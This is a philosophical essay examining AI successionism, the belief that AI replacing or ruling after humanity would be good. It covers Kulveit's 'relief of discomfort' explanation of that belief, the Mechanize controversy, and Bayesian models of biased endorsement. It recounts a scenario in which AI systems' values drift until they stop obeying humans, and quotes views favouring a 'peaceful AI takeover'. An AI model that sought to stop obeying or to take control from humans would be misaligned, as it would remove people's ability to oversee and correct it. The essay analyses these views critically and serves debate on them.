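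Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made this last point in general terms: he thought one could write a very similar essay about belief in the dangers of AI. The reader who defended reasoning mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that this belief appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret insight into something enormous. A third reader wondered whether his own high estimate of the chance of disaster was the comfortable one, since further bad news would hardly hurt him, and if the world was almost certainly lost, its loss wouldn't be his fault. Kulveit largely accepted the comparison. He said he had similar concerns about how belief in AI doom spreads and had made notes for a piece about it, but others had already written on the subject.

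We can't tell which side is wrong by asking which belief is comforting, since both may be. Discomfort may also explain too much. If hope and despair both relieve people, almost any settled opinion about AI could count as relief. To avoid this, Kulveit would have to say beforehand which attitude will comfort which people.

Ngo mainly objected to the order of the argument. He thinks it is bad form to psychologize political opponents before answering what they say. He wanted three separate pieces, or at least three parts in this order: a neutral account of how groups of ideas spread, a case against successionism, and an explanation of its appeal. Some readers disagreed strongly, and one said he cared far more about preventing the replacement of humanity than about understanding how ideas spread.

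Kulveit answered that readers tend not to see the point of an abstract account without an example, though he granted that he could have used several. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, readers who find successionism less attractive after reading his essay have learned nothing about whether it is true, because a similar essay about a true belief would have had much the same effect on them. The counter-arguments in his appendix are a better reason to reject it. For example, he says that humanity might one day choose to hand control to AI systems after becoming much wiser, but that this would be very different from losing control through competition.

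The strongest objection came from a reader who thought that Kulveit had wrongly assumed other people's minds work like his own, and that most successionists never felt the fear or sadness their view is supposed to relieve. In this reader's view, they expect technology to turn out well because it usually has, so they never seriously consider what might go wrong. Kulveit counts faith in progress among the sources of tension, but it only conflicts with warnings that a person takes seriously, so someone who ignores them has no conflict to resolve. He also has no adaptive preference in Elster's sense, because he never wanted the outcome that is supposed to be out of reach.

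Kulveit could say that relief came so quickly that these people didn't notice the discomfort. That is possible, since Elster's process also works without the person's knowledge. But then we would need other evidence of the discomfort, because otherwise nothing could count against the explanation. Nobody seems to have asked a decent sample of successionists whether they went through a period of dread.

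### The dispute over Mechanize

Explaining why a view spreads through a population doesn't explain why any particular person holds it. A rumour may spread because it is frightening, even if one of the people repeating it saw the event happen. Kulveit writes in his essay that he will mostly set aside individual choices, but he had a similar explanation in mind when he criticised three named people, one of whom replied.

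Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development and effects. *AI Startup Aims to Replace Every Human in the Workforce* (Johnivan, 2025) covered the company in April 2025. Fortune reported that the director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, had called Besiroglu a traitor for starting Mechanize.

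In *The future of AI is already written*, an essay published on their company's website in October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people discover technologies in a largely fixed order. They note that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as when lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Similarly, the Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies. They argue that governments can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They think a generation without human cloning is weak evidence against this, because cloning would take decades to bring benefits. They expect AI that replaces workers to be far more competitive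 than AI that assists them, and conclude that full automation is inevitable.

They then argue in a short section that it is also desirable, because it will bring abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They write that little can stop it and that "We should be glad," and in the next line they invite software engineers to apply for jobs.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Kulveit called the essay a fine example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and their minds supply justifications that make them heroes. He guessed that people who stake their careers, money and status on making human labour worthless will try hard not to see that they have a choice.

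Another commenter replied that the three had held similar views well before they started the company, so the views couldn't have come from a wish to justify it. Kulveit said he didn't follow their opinions closely but had found a 2023 comment by Barnett describing how AI might go wrong without a dramatic revolt. In it, people automate nearly all work, retire, and cede power to AI systems while keeping their titles. The systems are content to serve at first, but their values drift and they eventually decide to stop listening to humans, who end up powerless or extinct. Barnett thought this somewhat likely, called it "very bad" and wasn't sure what to do about it. Kulveit saw a shift from that to the 2025 position, which he summed up as the view that the outcome is inevitable and good and that people should bring it about sooner.

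Barnett replied in the same thread that his views had changed on various factual and moral questions, but by less than Kulveit inferred. He quoted another of his 2023 comments, in which he said that a peaceful AI takeover would be good, meaning one in which AI systems get legal rights and people hire them to run society "fair and square". He said he had worded the comment Kulveit found poorly, because he hadn't distinguished disempowerment by force, which he considers wrong, from a voluntary transfer of power through law and trade, which he thinks is likely to be good or at least neutral. He still considers the 2023 scenario his best guess about how things could go wrong.

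The dates support Barnett and the other commenter on one point, which is that his work at Mechanize can't have produced opinions he had already published. *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020) is a thread he added to for years on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In February 2024 he asked there why nobody on the forum was making the case for speeding up AI. He argued that a utilitarian who adds up welfare has no reason to favour human values, and so might prefer a huge population of AI systems to a small human one, even if the systems didn't share our goals. In April 2024 he wrote that he saw AI systems with goals of their own as having moral value comparable to that of humans, and that he was happy to give them some control of the future, as he would be to give it to human children. The February post appeared about fourteen months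 before the press coverage of Mechanize.

The need to justify Mechanize could still have strengthened Barnett's views. Bruckner distinguishes what first produces a preference from what sustains it, and someone may adopt a view because of an argument but later cling to it because their livelihood depends on it. Barnett had also worked at Epoch, close to the AI industry, before Mechanize existed, so Kulveit could argue that the pressure began earlier. But that is a different claim from the one about justifying the company, and the 2023 comments don't support it any better.

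Barnett's distinction doesn't fit the 2023 scenario neatly. People in that story hand over power willingly, which sounds like the kind of transfer he favours, but the AI systems later stop obeying and people may die out, which nobody agreed to. Barnett could consistently approve of the handover and call the ending very bad. This seems to fit his statement on the Effective Altruism Forum that human extinction would be very bad, though not the same as losing all value in the universe. On this evidence, he endorses a form of control succession but would regret the death of humanity even if AI systems lived on.

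Kulveit has better evidence that Barnett changed what he says about inevitability. In 2023 Barnett gave the bad outcome no more than an even chance, mainly because he thought people might use AI to foresee it and take steps against it. In 2025 he and his co-founders wrote that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever choices it makes. They left out his earlier reason for hope, and Kulveit thinks this omission strengthens his suspicion.

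But the two forecasts are about different things. In 2025 the three called full automation inevitable. Barnett had already treated automation as something that would happen in 2023, when he thought people might prevent the later loss of control and extinction. Someone can believe that machines will do all the work and that people can still affect what happens afterwards. The comparison is also between one man's forum comment and an essay that three people wrote for a company trying to hire staff. Barnett may have become more fatalistic in those two years, but the essay is poor evidence of it.

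Readers also disagreed about how much the essay's proportions reveal. About a tenth of it covers why automation would be good, and most of the rest covers why nobody can prevent it. One commenter said this was exactly how people would write if they thought they were doing something bad and had to justify it to themselves. Another thought the relative lengths were trivial evidence. A third suggested that the section on benefits was mainly there to lead into the job advertisement.

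The essay may also have given more space to inevitability than to benefits simply because its writers expected readers to doubt that claim more. The few paragraphs on benefits do give reasons, nearly all about what automation would do for humans. They leave out the moral case for AI systems that Barnett made in 2024. Kulveit suspected that the writers had tidied up this part for public relations, and pointed out that they don't say what role people would have in a fully automated economy. That may be a fair criticism of the essay's candour, but writers who leave out their most controversial belief may be quite comfortable with it and simply expect that others won't be.

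Kulveit's post also contains an alternative to his explanation. He says that, as far as he understands, at least one of the three holds an unusual moral philosophy in which AI systems matter simply because they have goals, and therefore sees the demise of humans as no great loss. If someone reached that conclusion through philosophy, discomfort isn't needed to explain it. Kulveit doesn't name the person, but he describes the philosophy as one that denies consciousness. That doesn't match Barnett's April 2024 statement that under various physicalist views we should expect AI systems to be conscious.

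We can't tell from these texts how Barnett felt in 2023, or what he would think now if he came to believe that people could keep AI systems under control. Someone persuaded by arguments could have written all of them, and so could someone who had found arguments for what he needed to believe. Barnett says he wants to speed up AI because it could save billions of lives. In 2024 he also said that he probably wouldn't accept a cure for ageing that made human extinction 40 percentage points more likely. Other people can assess these reasons without knowing his motives.

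The Mechanize essay can be criticised without guessing at anyone's motives. A commenter pointed out that a driver can stop a car by braking or by hitting a wall, and that passengers have a preference even if stopping is inevitable. Likewise, even if full automation is certain, when it comes and how people prepare for it may still matter a great deal. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. His reply opens with a line he credits to Albert Camus, that those who lack courage will always find a philosophy to justify it, but his argument about technology doesn't depend on it.

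### What each explanation predicts

Another commenter on Kulveit's memetics essay complained that people interested in how ideas spread mostly want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, and so don't make predictions that could fail. But Kulveit's account does yield some predictions that could fail. There are at least three rival accounts, and the table shows the order of events we would expect under each.

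| Explanation | Order of events | What we would expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of discomfort | Dread or guilt, then approval | People approve more after joining AI companies and as AGI seems nearer | Most successionists never dreaded AI succession |
| Selection | Approval, then the job | New recruits already approve more than similar people elsewhere, and objectors stay away or leave | Recruits start out like everyone else and change later |
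| Prior philosophy | Moral views, then approval | Approval depends on beliefs about consciousness and species, even among people who think AI succession avoidable | Approval follows the forecast while moral views stay the same |
| Wishful thinking | Approval, then the forecast | People who like the idea later come to think it more likely | The forecast changes first |

If a survey found that successionism is more common inside AI companies than outside, that would fit Kulveit's account, but it would fit selection just as well. Tomas, who has welcomed AI succession since he was twelve, would be more likely than most people to apply for a job at Lena's company. With enough recruits like him, successionism would be more common there than elsewhere even if nobody had changed their mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question people before they joined and again some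 years later.

Wishful thinking is easier to confuse with sour grapes than the table suggests. If people generally believe what they want to be true, those who dread AI succession should tend to think it unlikely, and so should never have to adapt to it. Kulveit's explanation requires people to accept an unwelcome forecast and then change what they want. AI builders complicate this because they may dread succession but have a reason to want it to be unavoidable.

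The evidence so far consists of single cases, and they support different conclusions. Moravec was enthusiastic about machine successors in 1988, when few people thought AGI was near, so pressure from its approach can't explain his enthusiasm. Kulveit might answer that his theory is about why such ideas spread, not who thinks of them first. The laboratory employee in Teslo's essay should be under as much pressure as anyone, yet his ranking of the possible futures hasn't changed. Shapiro gave up the belief in human replacement while AI was advancing quickly. The share of Americans who are angry about AI has risen as the technology has improved, though most of them may not expect AI succession and so have no need to reconcile themselves to it.

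Successionism may also be spreading less than the explanation assumes. Kulveit wrote partly about what he expected to happen, and we have no count of successionists, so there may be no trend to explain.

More than one of these explanations is probably true of somebody. Tomas could join the company because he already approves of AI succession, then hold the view more stubbornly once he has a reason to feel guilty. On present evidence, discomfort seems a better explanation of why some builders are so sure that nobody can stop AI than of why anyone thinks AI succession would be good. Believing that AI is inevitable gives a builder a direct excuse, whereas successionism is unpopular, and she doesn't need it if she believes the risk is small.

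Studying people who leave AI companies could help test this. After leaving, Lena would have no current work to justify, though she would still have her past work and might still own shares. If former employees generally became less certain that AI was unstoppable but still thought AI succession would be good, that would suggest that the need to justify their work had supported their forecast, while their approval of succession had another basis.

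## How much evidence an adapted endorsement provides

Whatever explains successionism in general, we sometimes have to decide how much weight to give one person's opinion. Lena says that AI succession would be good. She has trained AI models for years and has thought about the question more than most people, which would ordinarily be a reason to listen to her. But if we suspect her of sour grapes, her opinion should count for less. It isn't obvious how much less, or whether the reasons she gives should also count for less.

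### Where a belief comes from

People who make a debunking argument claim that a belief deserves less trust because its cause is unconnected with its truth. It is easy to go too far and conclude that the belief is false because of its disreputable origin, which is the genetic fallacy. For example, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess showed him formulas in his dreams, yet many of the formulas were correct.

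Still, we can't ignore origins altogether. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. The distinction is between sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth depends on the world. Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he would probably have believed the opposite if he had gone to Harvard.

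Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it helped to produce a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Lena's forecast fits this definition, apart from anything it taught her about human beings, because being unavoidable doesn't make AI succession better. But Vavova does not treat irrelevant influences as bad by definition. Every belief has some, and if they were all disqualifying, nobody could reasonably believe anything.

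The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in Cohen's position could count themselves lucky that their upbringing had led them to the truth. Vavova finds this absurd, because by the same reasoning a man who learned that a hypnotist had made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine could count himself lucky to have met a well-informed hypnotist.

She offers a more realistic case. A volunteer watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. The volunteer knows nothing about the subject, finds the data overwhelming and goes home with a puppy for their grandmother. The experimenters later write that half the videos contained subliminal cues to interpret the data in a particular way, and that everyone who saw the cues was convinced. They can't reveal who saw which videos.

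It wouldn't help the volunteer to reply that pets obviously do help, so he must have been in the half that didn't see the cues. But one of the experimenters could reasonably say that she was lucky not to have seen them. She might have been primed too, since almost anything might have happened to her, but she has no particular reason to think she was, whereas there is a 50% chance that the volunteer was primed.

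Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason" to think they are mistaken about it. The reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that people must revise any belief unless they have independent reason to think themselves reliable. Nobody can set aside all their beliefs at once and still establish that they are reliable, so the stricter rule leads to doubting everything.

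Lena's position is more like the volunteer's than the experimenter's. The studies of elections and driving laws suggest that forecasts sometimes change what people want, and according to her diary, she changed her mind in the months after she gave up hope. She can't dismiss this evidence by saying that humans really are cruel and that she was lucky to notice it when she did.

Lena might instead say that people can reasonably disagree about the value of the distant future, so it hardly matters which reasonable view her forecast pushed her towards. Some philosophers do think the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards, for example through bias or wishful thinking, and may discover this by learning what influenced them. If Lena has always thought that people should judge a thing by what it is like, not by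 whether they can have it, her diary suggests that she violated her own standard.

Lena would have a better defence if she could show, without relying on her own view of AI succession, that its opponents are even more biased than she is. She would then have less reason to defer to them. Vavova makes a similar point about Cohen, who she thinks could have kept his belief if he had had separate grounds for thinking that Harvard distorted its students' judgement more than Oxford did. For example, Harvard's leading philosopher might have been so charismatic that students copied his opinions, while Oxford's was dull.

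Roger White, in a 2010 paper called "You Just Believe That Because…", argued that worries like Cohen's get whatever force they have from more familiar sources, such as disagreement with other intelligent people. Vavova replies that the worry can survive when nobody disagrees. People brainwashed by a dictator into holding the same beliefs would still have reason to distrust those beliefs if they found out about the brainwashing. This matters for AI succession because adaptation could in principle spread to everyone. If nobody objected any more, there would be no disagreement to raise doubts, but people would be no better informed about whether succession was good.

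Vavova's principle has an awkward limit. She imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left with which to assess his own reliability, so the principle doesn't require him to change his mind. By the same reasoning, the more completely Lena's values have changed, the fewer others she has left to check them against, and the less she is obliged to revise them. The rest of us can set her values aside and still have our own.

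### Say-so and argument

Mathematicians could check whether one of Ramanujan's formulas was right by trying to prove it. Once they had a proof, it no longer mattered to them where he had got the formula.

Lena might argue that AI systems will one day have experiences, that these will be much happier than ours, and that a happy experience is worth the same whoever has it. She would conclude that a universe full of AI systems would be better than one full of humans.

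Anyone can assess the claim that a happy experience is worth the same whoever has it. Many philosophers have argued on each side, and Lena's diary has no bearing on whether the claim is true. There is also evidence about whether AI systems will have experiences, though not yet much agreement on how to interpret it. But Lena may say she can tell that AI systems will be happier than we are because she has worked with them for years. We are then relying on her judgement, so it matters whether she needed to believe this.

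Adaptation can also affect which arguments we hear. Perhaps Lena came across ten serious arguments about AI succession, remembered the four in favour and repeated them to us. Each is as good as it would be coming from anyone else. But we shouldn't conclude that there is little to say on the other side, as we might if an impartial person had looked into the matter and reported the same four.

So if we suspect Lena of sour grapes, we are justified in discounting her say-so, including on the parts of her arguments that we would have to take on trust. The suspicion doesn't refute her arguments or show that AI succession would be bad.

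### How much her say-so is worth

Lena's sister Marta, the chemistry teacher, has heard all the arguments and is still unsure. She wants to know how much Lena's opinion alone should sway her. We can work this out with invented numbers.

Suppose Marta starts with a probability of 0.2 that AI succession would be good, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an unbiased judge with Lena's knowledge would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were good and 0.2 if it were not. (Anyone who doubts that there are facts about what is good can read "good" as "what careful and fully informed people would approve of".) The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is its probability if succession is good divided by its probability if succession is not good, which here is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Marta updates by multiplying her odds by this ratio, which gives 4 to 4, so an unbiased endorsement would raise her probability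 from 0.2 to 0.5.

Now suppose that 60% of the time adaptation forces people in Lena's position to endorse AI succession whatever its merits, and that the other 40% of the time they judge it as an unbiased person would. The two probabilities become:

- if succession is good, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92
- if it isn't, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

The likelihood ratio is now 0.92 / 0.68, or about 1.35, so what Marta learned from her sister raises her probability only to about 0.25.

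The discount can be large even if she thinks Lena probably hasn't adapted. With a 20% chance of adaptation, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.33, and her probability rises to 0.37 instead of 0.5. The drop is this large because an unbiased judge rarely endorses a bad outcome, so even a modest number of forced endorsements makes up a large share of the mistaken ones. With a 90% chance of adaptation, the ratio is about 1.07, so the endorsement provides almost no evidence.

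However likely adaptation is, the ratio never falls below 1. If Marta knew for certain that Lena had adapted, the endorsement would provide no evidence and her probability would return to 0.2. If she had heard Lena's opinion before reading the diary, her probability would have risen to 0.5 and then fallen most of the way back. The fall would only correct for having given the opinion too much weight, though it could easily seem like evidence against AI succession. Going below 0.2 because Lena had adapted would be the genetic fallacy.

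Unlike an endorsement, a rejection of AI succession must reflect a judgment on the merits, because adaptation in this model never makes anyone reject it. The probability of a rejection is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if succession is good and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if it isn't. The ratio is 1/4, the same as for an unbiased judge, so a rejection would lower Marta's probability to about 0.06. The laboratory employee in Teslo's essay, who still ranked a human-led future first, roughly fits this case.

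### Ten colleagues who agree

Lena may point out that ten of her colleagues agree with her. Many weak endorsements can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. If all ten colleagues were unbiased and made their mistakes independently, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 4¹⁰, which is over a million. If each instead had a separate 60% chance of having adapted, the ratio would still be about 20.5, enough to raise Marta's probability from 0.2 to 0.84.

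But the ten work in the same building, read the same forecasts and eat lunch together, so their adaptation might not be independent. At the other extreme, either all ten adapt or none do. There is then a 60% chance that they all endorse AI succession because they have adapted, whether or not it is good. In the other 40% of cases, they all judge it fairly. The chance that ten fair judges all endorse succession is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.107, if it is good, and about one in ten million if it isn't. The probability of unanimous endorsement is therefore about 0.643 if succession is good and 0.600 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.07, so Marta's probability that succession is good rises from 0.2 to 0.21.

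Agreement among ten people therefore gives Marta less evidence than Lena alone did. Ten fair judges would seldom all agree, even about something good, so when all ten do, adaptation is by far the most likely explanation. On these numbers, she should be nearly 99% sure of this.

An even stranger consequence of the model is that a divided office would persuade Marta far more than a united one. If six colleagues endorse AI succession and four reject it, she can infer that adaptation didn't occur and give every opinion full weight. Four of the endorsements cancel out the four rejections, and the remaining two have a combined ratio of 16, which raises her probability to 0.8.

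That result is only a rough guide, because real adaptation would convert some of the office and leave others alone, and even fair-minded colleagues read the same books and share blind spots, so their errors wouldn't be independent. The true figure for ten agreeing colleagues presumably lies between 1.07 and 20.5, depending on how much they have influenced one another. Still, when people could all have reached the same view for the same bad reason, their agreement is weak evidence, and some honest disagreement makes the majority more credible.

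### Bias in the other direction

The discussion so far has considered only adaptation as a source of distorted judgement, which is unfair to successionists. Marta is human and used to a world that humans run, so she might recoil from AI succession however good it was. Successionists who call such reactions "speciesism" are also making a debunking argument.

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their evidence includes a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. The customers could choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% preferred to keep their current service, and only 5.7% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable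 power, 58.3% preferred to keep their current service, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

People with unreliable power may prefer to keep the service they have because they have already bought generators, so this preference doesn't have to be irrational. Bostrom and Ord grant that any single study is easy to explain in other ways, and they rely on the whole body of research. They also discuss loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. AI succession seems very likely to provoke this reaction, because it would take away things people know and love in return for goods nobody can picture clearly.

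Attachment is harder to classify. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had been given. Bostrom and Ord say these students may not have made a mistake, because people are allowed to grow fond of a mug. But they add that someone making an ethical judgement should find out what is best, not just report what she likes. On this view, Marta may love humanity, and people's grief at losing a human-led future counts against AI succession. But her love isn't itself evidence that a human-led future is better. Some philosophers would disagree, saying that loyalty to one's own kind is part of seeing what matters.

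For anyone who counts attachment as bias, the table adds to the model a chance that it forces a person to reject AI succession whatever its merits. The rest of the time, the judges are unbiased. Marta always starts at 0.2.

| What distorts the judge | Ratio of an endorsement | Marta's probability after it | Ratio of a rejection | Marta's probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
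| Adaptation, 60% | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Attachment, 60% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Adaptation, 60%, and attachment, 20% | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Adaptation, 30%, and attachment, 30% | 1.63 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

If attachment is the only bias, rejection is weak evidence and endorsement keeps its full weight. A successionist who had every reason to be loyal to humanity, and nothing to gain or to come to terms with, would deserve as much attention as the laboratory employee. When both biases are present, neither opinion moves Marta far, and rejection no longer has the full weight it had when adaptation was the only bias. Nobody has measured these percentages, so we don't know which row of the table describes the real debate.

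The two biases may also be less opposed than they appear in the table. If people favour whatever they regard as the default, they will resist AI succession while a human-led future seems normal, and favour succession once they come to think of it as settled. The same person could therefore show both biases at different times without any change in her psychology.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias. When people think it would be bad to increase something, we can ask them whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. That is possible, but most amounts aren't the best available, so they should explain why this one is. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

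Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence. Many people think that raising it would have bad consequences overall, but almost nobody thinks we should lower it. In one of their stories, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent gene therapy that restores them to normal. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this, so it is hard to see why the same gain in intelligence would have been bad if the chemical had never been there.

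We could apply the test to the share of important decisions that AI systems make. Marta opposes increasing it, but she would also be sorry if a new law banned the software that reads her father's brain scans. So she has to explain why this year's amount of AI decision-making happens to be the right amount. If she can't, some of her opposition probably comes from habit.

Bostrom and Ord consider several replies that opponents of enhancement might make, and think they all fail against enhancing intelligence. Some work much better as objections to AI succession. One is that the disruption of the transition might outweigh the benefits. Enhancement would mean things like rewriting the school curriculum, but the transition to AI succession could kill everyone. Another is that the change would be risky. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unknown results could be good as well as bad, and imagine a tribe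 of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, with no way of foreseeing music or poetry. A successionist could use the same example, but the tribe would be enhancing itself. A closer parallel to AI succession would be a tribe deciding whether to make way for some other creature.

That leads to the reply that a change can be good only if it is good for somebody who already exists or will exist anyway. On this view, creating happy AI systems does nothing to make up for the loss of the people they replace. Bostrom and Ord admit that even greatly enhancing existing people is more problematic on this view, since it might turn them into somebody else.

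The test also gives less definite results for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote. It would not be surprising if the best level of AI decision-making lay somewhere between none and all, even though it would be a coincidence if it were exactly this year's level. Marta could consistently accept that AI systems should make somewhat more decisions than they do now and oppose letting them make every decision that matters.

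The test may not apply to experiential succession. If no AI system has experiences yet, AI systems' share of experience is zero, and there is no lower share to compare it with. Zero could easily be the best value without any coincidence, as it is for lead in drinking water.

The test is therefore better at exposing a reflex against AI in general than at settling whether opposition to AI succession is biased. But it might still change Marta's starting point. Suppose it convinces her that her 0.2 was mostly habit, and that without the habit she would have said 0.5. Lena's adapted endorsement, with a ratio of 1.35, would then take her from 0.5 to about 0.57, so reflecting on her own bias would have moved her much further than her sister's opinion did. But she shouldn't assume that this reflection will move her at all. Finding a bias against AI succession isn't an argument for succession, just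 as finding adaptation isn't an argument against it, and she might set the habit aside and still think that 0.2 was about right.

### Approval after the event

A successionist might say that we should consider how those who come after AI succession would feel about it, rather than how people feel today. If the successors would be glad it happened, perhaps we should be glad now.

The reasoning has some support from the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, a person who knows that tomorrow morning she will be 70% confident of rain in the afternoon should be 70% confident of it today. More generally, her present probability for a claim *A*, given that her later probability for *A* will be *r*, should be *r*. This is sensible if she expects to form her later opinion by looking at the sky, because knowing that she will find good evidence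 of rain already gives her a reason to expect rain.

The principle fails when she expects something other than evidence to change her mind. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it knows that in an hour he will be sure he can fly, but he should not be sure of it now.

Whether we should defer to later approval of AI succession therefore depends on what would cause that approval. Suppose first that people would learn from living through succession, and would approve with probability 0.95 if it was good and 0.05 if it was not, so that their approval would have a likelihood ratio of 19. If a reliable messenger from the future told Marta that they approved, her probability that succession is good should rise from 0.2 to 0.83. But she has no messenger, and by her own figures the chance that these people will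 approve is only 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. She can't be confident that they will learn succession was good unless she is already fairly confident that it will be.

Now suppose Marta is 95% sure that people will approve, because people get used to things. Laurin's study of Trump's inauguration covered only a few days, and a few generations under AI rule would give people much longer to adjust. Then even the messenger's report could hardly change her view. She gives succession a 0.2 probability of being good, so the probability that it is good and people approve of it can't be more than 0.2. Once she hears that they approve, her probability that it is good can't be more than 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. In general, the surer someone is that people will approve of an outcome she thinks is probably bad, the less hearing of their approval can change her view of it.

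Later approval may be a poor guide even when nobody has made a mistake. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined what she called "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. In one of her cases, a fifteen-year-old could have a baby now or wait until she is ready to bring one up. If she has the baby now, she will come to love it, and years later she will be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have meant having a different child. There will be nothing wrong with her gladness, but it will come from her love for that child, not from discovering that fifteen was a good age to have one, so it gives her no reason to have a baby now.

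The same could be true after control succession. People who grew up under AI rule would owe it their friends, their marriages and probably their existence, because a different history would have produced different people. They could reasonably be glad of it even if a human-led future would have been much better. The AI systems could be glad too, for similar reasons, or because their makers had trained them to be.

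If AI succession killed most of humanity, a survey taken afterwards would also leave out the people with the strongest grounds for complaint. If it killed everyone, any approval would come from the successors.

In many cases, though, an experience both teaches people something and changes them, and the two effects are hard to separate. L. A. Paul made such cases well known in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines a person who has the chance to become a vampire and whose friends have all done so already. They tell her that it is wonderful, that they would never go back, and that she can't understand what it is like until she tries. They know something she doesn't, but becoming a vampire also changes what a person cares about, and anyone who became one might say the same. Paul thinks that people facing such a choice can't settle it by imagining how much they would enjoy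 the result, and that they may have to ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

One person can decide to make that discovery for herself. It is much harder to see how anyone could decide to make it for eight billion people, many of whom do not want to make it. If we did want to learn from the vampires, any who regretted the change would provide better evidence than those who were enthusiastic about it. They would know what being a vampire was like, and their regret would be harder to explain away because becoming a vampire should have made them approve of the change.

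## Coming to terms with an outcome without calling it good

Marta may learn almost nothing about AI succession from Lena's approval of it, but Lena may still have been wise to stop fighting it. She used to lie awake over a future she believed she couldn't change, and she no longer does. If she was right that nobody could change it, lying awake helped no one.

For more than two thousand years, philosophers have recommended something like the change she made. Their best arguments justify giving up a hope, ceasing to want something, and being glad of a life that a bad event made possible. None of these requires her to think the event was good.

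### Wanting less

In *The Handbook*, the Stoic Epictetus, who was born a slave, advises his readers to "wish the things which happen to be as they are" and promises that those who do will live tranquilly. The same book, in Elizabeth Carter's translation, *The Enchiridion, or Manual, of Epictetus*, opens by distinguishing our opinions, desires, aversions and actions, which are in our power, from our bodies, property and reputations, which are not. Anyone who wants things outside their power depends on luck and on other people.

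Epictetus gives Lena a reason not to torment herself over the fate of the species, but no reason to stop asking whether she should be training AI models for a living. Her own actions, including that work, are on his list of things in her power.

His advice to wish for whatever happens sounds like endorsement, and for the Stoics it partly was, because they believed that a wise providence arranged events. For a reader who doesn't believe this, the only reason to follow the advice is the promise of tranquillity. The Stoics could also be calm about an outcome without being neutral about it. They held that only good character is truly good, but still classed health as something to prefer and illness as something to avoid. A Stoic can go to the doctor, follow the treatment and stay calm if it fails. Lena could likewise go on preferring a human-led future without letting her peace of mind depend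 on it.

Buddhist teachers trace suffering to craving. They train people to watch a craving come and go until it no longer controls them, and to notice that everything they might cling to is impermanent, which presumably includes the human species. A monk who no longer craves grapes doesn't need to believe they are sour. He would also be wary of craving whatever he got instead. Someone who used meditation to let go of humanity and then longed for machines to fill the galaxy would have exchanged one craving for another.

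These practices are forms of character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own desires. Elster exempted character planning from his criticism but thought that people rarely do it. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey defends a much more common process, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation after the period when Stoicism began. A person wants something she is very unlikely to get, the wanting makes her unhappy, and she stops wanting it. She can do this without following a regimen, for example by burning an old lover's photographs. The change can even be largely unconscious, provided she was aware on some level that she wasn't getting what she wanted and had no reason to expect that to change.

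Breakey argues first that adapting our wants can make us happier. People who want what they can't get are fearful while they wait and disappointed when they fail. Some wants are unpleasant in themselves, like an itch, and pursuing them takes time and money from other things. He also argues that adaptation can increase autonomy, which Elster thought it damaged. Epictetus warned that anyone who can give or withhold what we want is our master. If Lena's happiness depends on what a few executives decide, they have that kind of power over her, and she can reduce it by caring less. Breakey adds that most people want to be happy, so on reflection they would approve of a change in their wants that made them happier.

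This is a strong case for letting Lena want a human-led future less, at least if the outcome really is fixed. But Breakey thinks the fox went further, because he decided that nobody would like the grapes.

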